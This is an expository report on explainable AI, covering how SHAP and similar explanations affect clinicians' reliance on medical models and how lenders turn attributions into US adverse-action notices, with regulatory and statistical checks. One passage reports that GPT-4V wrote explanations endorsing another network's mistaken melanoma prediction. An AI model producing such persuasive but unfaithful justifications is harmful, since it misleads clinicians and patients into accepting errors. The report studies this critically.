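Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the training data. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop was not significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have had a lower average error if they had copied its estimates.

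Participants reacted to the explanations in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some people's estimates became less accurate with explanations. Nicolson and colleagues could not use age, experience or earlier opinions of AI to predict who would benefit, but the people who improved tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped them.

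Explanations slightly increased participants' confidence but had no significant effect on their trust or reliance. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but this increase was not significant either. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

### Doctors and the public

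*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared how explanations affect doctors and the public. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

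| What people saw | Change when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations produced the largest overall gain but also did the most harm when the AI was wrong. The overall result was positive only because the AI was right so often. If the two effects stayed the same, written explanations would stop helping once the AI's accuracy fell to about 61%, because the gain when it was right (0.61 × 13.4) would roughly equal the loss when it was wrong (0.39 × 21.1). This calculation treats all errors alike, but missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole, and most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

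GPT-4V was explaining another network's prediction, so its text did not record how that network reached its answer. In one case, the network mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's text supported the mistake by describing the mole's shape, colour and border as signs of cancer. GPT-4V is also several years old, and a newer language model might disagree with the network's predictions more often.

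In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Their first answer was correct 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Physicians who saw only the prediction improved most, and those who read GPT-4V's explanations improved least, but the difference was not significant. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

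Wrong predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. A comparison with 320 medical students supports this explanation, because the students deferred to the AI more often on the same task. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A test on diseases they usually recognise would show more clearly whether they can resist bad advice.

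It also mattered whether participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Among physicians who read GPT-4V's explanations, seeing the answer first raised by 19 points the share who were right only when the AI was right. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

### Why a familiar explanation is reassuring

Clinicians judge an explanation against what they already know. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Each saw the same prediction for one patient, based on seven clinical measurements and explained in three ways. Most preferred SHAP. They liked its chart and found it convincing that the important features were the ones they expected.

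That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can use all the right features and still combine them badly, or miss the one fact that makes a patient different. The interviewees had no outcome to compare with the prediction, so they could judge only whether the explanation was plausible.

An explanation can look plausible even when the prediction is wrong. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from a UK working group, in which a neural network was 97% confident that a simulated patient was at high risk of a heart attack. LIME attributed the prediction to the patient's age (over 75), irregular heart rhythm, kidney disease, past stroke and weight. These are sensible reasons, but the patient was low-risk in the data. A doctor who checked the prediction against this list would have found nothing wrong.

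Developers can also make an explanation more familiar without improving the model. After asking specialists to review their system's explanations, He and colleagues added penalties to the attribution calculation so that the results would fit medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been halved from 6 units to 3, and the patient's blood glucose had risen. In the original explanation, this combination counted toward a lower dose, which made no medical sense. After the change, it counted toward a higher one.

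The constraints changed the explanation but not the dosing model. The specialists picked the three features they considered most important in each case, and the share of these that appeared in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. If the original attribution was a calculation error, the constraints may have made the explanation more faithful to the model. But if the model really did lower the dose in response to the rise in glucose, the constraints hid a dangerous fault from the people best placed to recognise it.

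### How good is the evidence?

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers judged 31 studies to be at high risk of bias and eight at low risk, partly because they gave the worst rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians.

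The table covers studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness for clinical work | 22 | 20 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 |

Researchers have studied clinicians' trust in explanations far more often than whether explanations protect patients from a model's errors. Of the six safety studies, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

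The 23 positive results for decisions are also less impressive than they look. In one of these studies, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions alone, and to 88.5% with explanations added. The further gain from the explanations was not significant. The only study in live clinical use found that 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing a model's predictions and heat maps.

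Evidence about other kinds of data has similar weaknesses. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods in Clinical Decision* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 evaluations, most of which used SHAP or heat maps and had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased trust and confidence but often took more mental effort to use. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 heart studies, almost half of which did not evaluate their explanations. Only 11% used feedback from health professionals.

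### The case for explanations, and the main objection

The best argument for explanations is that a doctor may have information about a patient that the model lacks. Suppose a model predicts kidney failure mainly from one blood test, and the doctor knows that the laboratory spoiled the sample. A feature ranking with that test at the top gives the doctor a good reason to discount the prediction. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, similarly credits SHAP with supporting discussion of individual patients and exposing implausible behaviour in a model.

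Some experiments also report better decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues report an improvement among dermatologists. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared AI advice with the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat. Average agreement was 0.42 with the checklist, 0.63 with AI advice that listed feature contributions and 0.76 with AI advice that showed similar cases. But the comparison with the checklist changed both the source of the advice and how it was explained, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanation.

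Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam make the best-known objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients trustworthy or transparent, and that regulators should not require explanations for clinical models. They would prefer that developers test models thoroughly on data from the hospital that supplied the training records and on data from elsewhere. They call such testing "a more direct means" of achieving the goals people set for explanations (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues).

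The experiments since 2021 mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues on catching mistakes. Haas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate overall but less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. Validation would not solve the problem of the spoiled blood sample, however, because it can show that a model is right about 90% of patients but not whether a particular patient is among the other 10%.

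Explanations designed to prevent uncritical acceptance may do better. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, the two studies with positive safety results both used such designs. One deliberately added friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations. Both designs give the clinician a reason to consider that the model might be wrong, whereas an ordinary SHAP chart explains only the answer the model gave.

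### What medical regulators ask for

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical devices. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so most of the experiments above concern products that would not qualify.

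A feature importance ranking alone is a poor basis for an independent review. It shows which inputs affected the prediction, but a clinician also needs to know which patients the model learned from, how accurate it is for similar patients and what relevant information it lacks. The clinician also needs time to use this information. Letting clinicians review a recommendation does little to protect patients if the explanation leads most of them to accept the advice.

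Clinical systems often count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. Haas and colleagues explain that high-risk systems must meet stricter requirements for transparency and human oversight, so that users can interpret the output and intervene when necessary.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) convened the working group of regulators, clinicians and data scientists that Alattal and colleagues describe. The regulators were most interested in global feature rankings. They saw three models for predicting heart attacks, each with a different top five, and concluded that developers should compare several models before choosing one. They also wanted clinicians to check whether the top features made sense for the intended use.

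The clinicians wanted a short briefing on what the model takes into account. They found local explanations helpful for trust, but found the LIME charts confusing and too slow to read in a busy clinic. The data scientists had thought the same charts were simple.

The group also discussed a pilot study in which eight other clinicians assessed ten simulated patients before and after seeing a model's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. In five of the six cases where they had disagreed with the model, they changed their diagnosis to match it. Their accuracy improved overall, but most of the clinicians correctly judged one patient to be at high risk of a heart attack, then switched to the model's incorrect prediction of low risk.

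The regulators saw this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. The group's non-binding recommendations are to prefer a simple model where it performs about as well as a complex one, to document the patients for whom a model works badly, and to train clinicians to recognise when to disregard it.

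## What must a lender explain, and can a ranking supply it?

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, and those reasons must match what its model actually scored. A feature importance ranking can supply candidate reasons, but the lender has to decide whom to compare the applicant with, which features to treat as a single reason, and how to word the result. The law leaves most of these decisions to the lender, and each can change the reasons the applicant receives.

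### What US law requires

Congress created the duty in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of the regulation. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either send a statement of specific reasons, known as an adverse action notice, or tell the applicant about the right to request one. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

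Shanklin and colleagues quote the parts of the official interpretation that matter most for a ranking. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a scoring system made the decision, "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". A lender therefore can't omit a principal reason because it looks odd. For example, under the interpretation, a lender must disclose a car's age if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

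The rules are otherwise loose. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons, though it says that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

Shanklin and colleagues say these rules have two purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, which works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so they could improve their applications or correct errors.

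The CFPB issued two circulars on how the duty applies to newer models. The 2022 circular stated that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. The 2023 circular warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from the regulation's sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB withdrew both in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. The duty still applies, because the Act and the official interpretation did not change, and neither makes an exception for complicated models.

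A 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on deliberately treating protected groups differently.

### From attributions to a notice

A lender can turn attributions into a notice in five steps:

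1. Choose a reference, which is the applicant or group of applicants to compare with the refused one.
2. Sort the model's features into groups that an applicant would recognise as reasons, such as "late payments".
3. Divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the groups.
4. Take the groups that contributed most to the refusal, usually no more than four, and ignore any that counted in the applicant's favour.
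5. Put each one into words.

The first step can determine the result. Suppose a lender's risk score is 0.5 times utilisation plus 0.3 times the debt ratio, both in per cent, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 40. An applicant with utilisation of 60 and a debt ratio of 50 scores 45, so the lender refuses the application. Because the model adds the effects of the two features, each feature's attribution is its weight times the applicant's value minus the reference value.

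| Reference | Utilisation | Debt ratio | Points due to utilisation | Points due to debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 50 | 30 | 5 | **6** |
| Average approved applicant | 30 | 28 | **15** | 6.6 |
| Average applicant who only just passed | 56 | 38 | 2 | **3.6** |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. Utilisation ranks first in the second row because approved applicants as a whole use much less of their credit than this applicant does. Applicants who only just passed use almost as much as this one, so utilisation explains little of why they passed and this applicant did not.

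A notice that lists two reasons would include both features whichever reference the lender used. But if the notice lists four reasons chosen from 30 features, a different reference can change which reasons the applicant sees.

The official interpretation describes two acceptable methods. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Or it can make the same comparison with the average for all applicants. It can also use another method that gives substantially similar results to either. Comparing the applicant with the average approved applicant is not one of the two described methods, and in this example it gives a different leading reason from both.

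Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them. An applicant who wants to qualify also needs to know how they fell short of the standard, not how they differ from the lender's best customers.

### How often the reference changes the reason

Lenders that agree to compare refused applicants with those who only just passed can still give different reasons for a refusal. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov compared each refused applicant with 50 who had only just passed. They chose the 50 either at random or by similarity to the refused applicant, measured by how often the model's trees sorted both into the same final branch. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants.

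One of them is the applicant whose contributions were set out at the start, with an account at least 90 days past due and utilisation of 53%:

| | Random near-passing applicants | Most similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an account at least 30 days past due | 54% | 100% |
| Average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of past delinquency (log-odds) | **+1.87** | +0.61 |
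| Contribution of revolving credit (log-odds) | −0.07 | **+1.14** |
| Total gap (log-odds) | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Everyone in the second group had also paid late, so delinquency did less to set this applicant apart. The applicant's utilisation, however, was about twice the group's average. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. But both groups consist of applicants at or just above the passing standard, so the official interpretation doesn't clearly favour either group.

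The model made much less difference. Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov could replace the fitted model with the true rule for defaults while keeping the same references. The leading reason stayed the same for 93.2% of applicants. Switching to another boosting program left it unchanged for 94% to 97%. These figures come from a model that fitted its data well, and a poor model would do worse. Still, a lender that validates its model carefully but accepts the software's preset reference may be overlooking the bigger influence on its notices.

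### Grouping features and finding the words

A single feature often makes a poor reason. A credit file may contain a balance, a limit and a utilisation rate, which is the balance divided by the limit. Sudjianto and Burakov replace all three together, because changing one alone would create a record that no applicant could have. Grouping also stops a lender from overlooking a problem that is spread over several features. Five measures of late payment might each fall outside the top four, even if together they outweigh everything else. Broader categories can also keep a reason from changing when the lender retrains the model, as the simulated loan applications with five kinds of income showed.

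A lender usually can't find a group's contribution by adding up the SHAP values of its features. Suppose features A, B and C raise a score by 6 points, but only when all three are present. Shapley's rule gives each feature 2 points, so A and B add up to 4. If the lender treats A and B as one group from the start, the rule splits the 6 points equally between the group and C, so the group gets 3. If a separate feature, D, contributes 3.5 points, the group ranks above D when the lender adds up SHAP values but below D when it calculates the group's value directly. The lender should form the groups before computing the attributions.

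The calculation doesn't provide the wording of the explanation either. A large contribution from "revolving credit" could reflect a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. In Sudjianto and Burakov's case, the applicant's limit was close to the average for similar applicants but the balance was about twice theirs, which suggests high utilisation. Someone has to make that comparison for each kind of refusal or write a program that does.

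An accurate phrase can also give the wrong impression. When this applicant was compared with the random sample, the age of the credit file was the second-largest adverse contribution, so a notice with two reasons would list past delinquency and length of credit history. Most people would think their history was too short, but here a long history had raised the risk score. Regulation B allows this wording because the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted.

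### A bank's proposed procedure

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo published a detailed procedure for choosing reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) begin by noting that the reasons are easy to find when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, but hard to find when features interact.

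Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, applies Shapley's rule to the difference between the applicant's score and that of one approved reference profile. Because the profile has a value for every factor, the method doesn't need to average over a population of filled-in records. With six factors, the calculation takes 64 runs of the model. The factors with the largest contributions become the reasons in the notice.

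Nair and colleagues discuss several reference points, including the point on the approval boundary closest to the refused applicant, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. That profile may not match any real person, and it is likely to be well above the passing standard. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that reference points near the boundary, which Nair and colleagues' procedure allows, suit the purpose of a notice.

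They find B-Shap's handling of interactions harder to justify. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Improvement if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | **3** | 3 |
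| Recent inquiries | **2.5** | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | **4** |
| High utilisation | 2 | **4** |

B-Shap splits the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries but not utilisation. Yet changing the utilisation figure alone would improve the score more than changing either of the listed factors. If that figure were a mistake in the applicant's credit file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

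Ranking factors by the last column would create the opposite problem in other cases. Suppose a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor scores zero and the notice omits the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that works in both cases. A lender could at least compare the two columns and review the refusals where they disagree, since the 64 runs already include every figure it needs.

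Shanklin and colleagues also worked out which test of faithfulness the procedure implies. The test replaces various groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and records how much the score improves each time. A notice does well if the improvement tends to be larger when more of its stated reasons are among the replaced factors. When the test weights the groups as Shapley's rule does, B-Shap always selects the best notice of a given length, so an auditor who used this test would only be checking the procedure against itself.

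### Tests of explanation tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study by the nonprofit FinRegLab with the researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested several companies' tools and open-source ones for explaining underwriting models. Some tools reliably identified features that mattered to a model's predictions, but no tool or technique was best for every regulatory task. A tool that did well elsewhere may therefore not suit a lender's own model.

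Banks have since reached a similar position. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) grew out of discussions with banks in a working group under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It describes lenders checking that an explanation technique is reliable in the setting where they will use it. The framework does not necessarily represent the OCC's views, and it describes what banks do but does not measure whether their notices are accurate.

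It also shows why lenders want to use machine learning models, even ones that are hard to explain. In FinRegLab's earlier simulations, machine learning raised approval rates by as much as 4% at the risk levels that mainstream lenders would probably accept. At 2023 levels of lending, that would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages. Uncertainty about what regulators expect has held back adoption, especially at small and medium-sized banks.

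### Does a true reason help the applicant?

A true reason doesn't necessarily show an applicant the easiest way to qualify. In the worked example, the applicant scored 45 and needed 40 or less. The debt ratio was the leading reason when the applicant was compared with those who only just passed. The applicant could pass by cutting only the debt ratio, from 50% to 33%, or only utilisation, from 60% to 50%.

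With a credit limit of $10,000, the applicant could lower utilisation that far by paying off $1,000. If the applicant earns $4,000 a month, lowering the debt ratio to 33% would mean reducing monthly debt payments from $2,000 to about $1,330. The notice correctly lists the debt ratio first, but most people would find it easier to pay off the $1,000.

A reason for refusing a loan can be true even if the applicant can't act on it. For example, nobody can undo a payment missed last year. Cheon and colleagues found that most SHAP lists contained no single feature that could reverse the refusal. This doesn't mean the lists were false, but it does show that a list of reasons is a poor substitute for advice, which Regulation B doesn't require lenders to give.

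An applicant needs to see the data to contest a decision. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, so the applicant can check the report and dispute any mistakes. But PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that an applicant's rights over a rental history depend on how the lender obtained it. Two people given the same reason, "rental history", could therefore have different ways to challenge it.

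### Duties to explain in Colorado and the EU

Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and provide a way to correct inaccuracies.

This would help the applicant whose utilisation figure was wrong. The federal notice in that example listed only delinquency and inquiries, but the full data would include the mistaken figure. But a list of 79 inputs doesn't show which ones mattered, so the Colorado disclosure can't replace the reasons. An applicant with both could first check the entries behind the stated reasons, then the rest.

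EU data protection law gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how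 much the customer can see.

For the applicant in the worked example, such an explanation might read, "If you had been using 50% of your credit instead of 60%, you would have passed." A feature importance ranking can't supply that sentence. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions give no general guarantee about what happens when a feature changes, so the lender has to test the change on the model. A ranking is therefore a better starting point for a US notice than for the kind of explanation the European court described.

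Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Attributions could help explain the main elements, but they don't show what role the system played, such as whether an employee reviewed the score or simply accepted it. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

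### What bank supervisors expect

US bank supervisors also expect banks to understand their models, but they recently relaxed these expectations. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model-risk guidance they had used since 2011. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

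An inaccurate adverse action notice violates the law whatever the guidance recommends, so a bank can still get into trouble over a poor explanation. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that supervisors will criticise weak risk management when it is linked to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance therefore covers a boosted-tree credit model but appears to exclude a language model that turns the credit model's SHAP values into a refusal letter, even though the language model could introduce an error into the letter.

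Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report that lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced AI systems. On November 4, 2026, the agency published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The title uses the federal government's new term for AI.

The OCC's framework creates no new obligations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that examiners should adapt their reviews to the importance of each use and should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks may classify their uses of AI by possible consequences and degree of human oversight instead of technical sophistication. On that basis, a simple scorecard used to refuse mortgages could deserve more scrutiny than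 an advanced model used to sort internal email.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework later that month. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objected that the framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and that it omits the principle that directors and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

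US law already guarantees most applicants the first of these. Better Markets (2026) told members of Congress in August that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires specific, accurate reasons and that regulators should enforce it. The call for audits is the more useful proposal, because applicants can't tell whether a plausible reason is the real one, so someone with access to the model has to check.

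An accurate notice can also leave discrimination undetected. PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that the rent and employment records lenders use can act as proxies for unfair lending. If a model relies on rental history, "rental history" is a true reason, but no single applicant can tell from it whether the feature is standing in for race, because that requires comparing outcomes across groups. Better Markets argues that such comparisons are often the only way to detect discrimination by proxy, and it wants Congress to write them into law. The 2026 change to Regulation B removed the test that had given lenders a legal reason under that regulation to make these comparisons.

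Supervisors in other countries face the same difficulty with explanations. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, warns that methods such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors could accept models that are harder to explain if they perform better and banks add safeguards, such as closer monitoring and human oversight. That may be reasonable for a model that flags suspicious payments. It doesn't work for a US credit refusal, because the law requires accurate reasons for the applicant, and closer monitoring doesn't provide them.

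## How should a ranking be checked and reported, and when is a readable model better?

Analysts should check a ranking against the claim they want it to support, because good evidence for one claim can be useless for another. If a readable model predicts almost as well as a complex one, using it makes some of these checks unnecessary. Readable models come very close to complex ones in predictive performance on several public health and credit datasets.

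### The checking procedure

1. Write down the claim in one sentence. It should make clear whether it concerns one prediction, the model in use, or models trained on this kind of data in general.
2. Choose the method and the reference that fit the claim before seeing any results.
3. Measure the sampling error. Repeat the calculation with different random draws and reference records, and keep adding samples until the top features pass a verification test or are clearly too close to separate.
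4. If the claim goes beyond the model in use, retrain the model and compare the rankings.
5. Change the top features and rerun the model to check that they affect its output as claimed.
6. Report features as a group if their order is uncertain.

The table applies the second and fourth steps to five claims.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Retrain? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's accuracy depends on the make of the scanner | Permutation importance on records that the model did not train on | No |
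| Late payments are the main reason this applicant scored worse than those who only just passed | SHAP values from the model in use, with near-passing applicants as the reference | No |
| The model uses age directly | Marginal SHAP, or changing the recorded age and rerunning the model | No |
| Paying off $1,000 would reverse this refusal | Changing the balance and rerunning the model | No |
| Models trained on these borrowers rely more on late payments than on utilisation | Attributions averaged over many retrained models | Yes |

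An analyst should check for sampling error before testing the effect of retraining, because otherwise they can't tell which of the two changed a ranking. Sampling error also takes less effort to reduce. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that when KernelSHAP was recalculated for one fixed neural network, using 200 reference records instead of 50 cut the share of unstable feature pairs from 11% to 4%.

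Retraining also changes the ranking more with some methods than with others. In the same paper's tests on breast cancer data, retraining made the order of 41% of feature pairs unstable with TreeSHAP and 91% with permutation importance.

For the fifth step, a lender could replace refused applicants' late-payment records with those of people who were narrowly approved, rerun the model and measure how far the scores improve. It should then do the same with a low-ranked feature as a control. It should change collinear features together, and do the same for features calculated from each other.

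### Testing a gap across retrained models

Suppose a lender retrains its model 25 times. The mean attributions are 0.40 for late payments, 0.31 for utilisation and 0.30 for debt ratio. To test whether the gap between two features could be due to chance, the analyst subtracts one attribution from the other within each model. This gives 25 paired differences, whose mean and standard deviation (SD) go into a Z-test:

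Z = |mean difference| / (SD / √M)

M is the number of models. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 for both pairs in the table, the standard error is 0.10/√25, or 0.02.

| Pair | Mean difference | Z | Single models expected to reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and utilisation | 0.09 | 4.5 | 18% |
| Utilisation and debt ratio | 0.01 | 0.5 | 46% |

A Z of at least 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The lender can therefore report late payments as ranked first, with utilisation and debt ratio tied for second.

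The last column shows why the result applies only to the average. The gap between late payments and utilisation is 0.9 standard deviations, so if the differences are normally distributed, about 18% of single models will rank utilisation above late payments. Training 100 models with the same gap would raise Z to 9, but about 18% of single models would still reverse the order.

*The Attribution Impossibility* understates how often single models reverse the order of a pair of features. It gives a reversal rate of at most about 2.5% for pairs with a Z of 1.96 or more. But by the paper's own formula, a pair with a Z of 1.96 over 25 models will be in the opposite order in about 35% of single models. With 25 models, a reversal rate of 2.5% would require a Z of 9.8.

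The formula was reasonably accurate when the researchers checked it on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. When the gap was between half and one standard deviation, it predicted reversals in 22.7% of models, and the actual figure was 22.9%. For smaller gaps, it predicted 40% but the actual figure was 18%, so the 46% figure for utilisation and debt ratio may be too high.

Two tied features may still differ in importance. Here, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in importance between utilisation and debt ratio runs from about −0.03 to 0.05. If the true difference is 0.01, the lender would need about 384 models for even a 50% chance of detecting it.

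The paper suggests testing suspicious pairs with five models first and training at least 25 if the test fails to separate them. Five models are too few to establish a tie. Even the clear gap between late payments and utilisation would give a Z of only about 2.0, which is below the 2.78 that should be the cutoff for five models. The cutoff is that high because so few models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. An analyst who tests every pair also needs a stricter cutoff. Thirty features make 435 pairs, and if all of them were tied, a 5% test would separate about 22 by chance.

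### Ranking in tiers

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find ties in the explanation of a single prediction without retraining. The method keeps the tree's splits fixed and calculates how far each attribution could move if the training data had included a few more people with unknown outcomes.

Suppose 20 of the 60 training patients at the end of one branch have diabetes, so the tree estimates a risk of 33.3% there. One more patient would change this to 32.8% or 34.4%, depending on whether that patient has diabetes. If the branch had only five patients, two of them with diabetes, one more would change the estimate from 40% to 33% or 50%. A SHAP value for a tree is a weighted sum of these estimates, so a program can calculate its lowest and highest possible values. In the cautious version, the program places the extra patients wherever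 they would change the attribution most.

Zhu and colleagues applied this to a tree that predicts diabetes, allowing for two extra patients. The table shows the possible size of each attribution for two people, ignoring its direction.

| Feature | Woman aged 21, predicted not diabetic | Woman aged 51, predicted diabetic |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | 0.133–0.141 | 0.334–0.365 |
| Body mass index | 0.122–0.135 | 0.084–0.095 |
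| Age | 0.053–0.073 | 0.027–0.034 |
| Family history score | 0.019–0.022 | 0.099–0.114 |

For the younger woman, the ranges for glucose and body mass index overlap, so either could rank first. Both are well above age, so they share a tier above it. For the older woman, glucose is clearly first. Her family history score ranks above body mass index, but only 0.004 separates the two ranges, so Zhu and colleagues warn that this order might be fragile.

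Overlapping ranges don't always mean that the order of two attributions could change, because the lowest value of one and the highest value of the other may require different outcomes for the same extra patients. Zhu and colleagues recommend calculating the range of the difference between the attributions instead, although their own experiments compare the two separate ranges.

They also compared the widths of the ranges with how much the attributions varied across 100 retrained models. The rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. The method is therefore a quick way to find fragile attributions in a forest, but it can't replace retraining because it keeps the splits fixed. It can't show, for example, what would happen if a new tree split on income instead of debt ratio. In the forests, the ranges tended to be wider for borderline predictions,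 where a small change could also reverse the decision.

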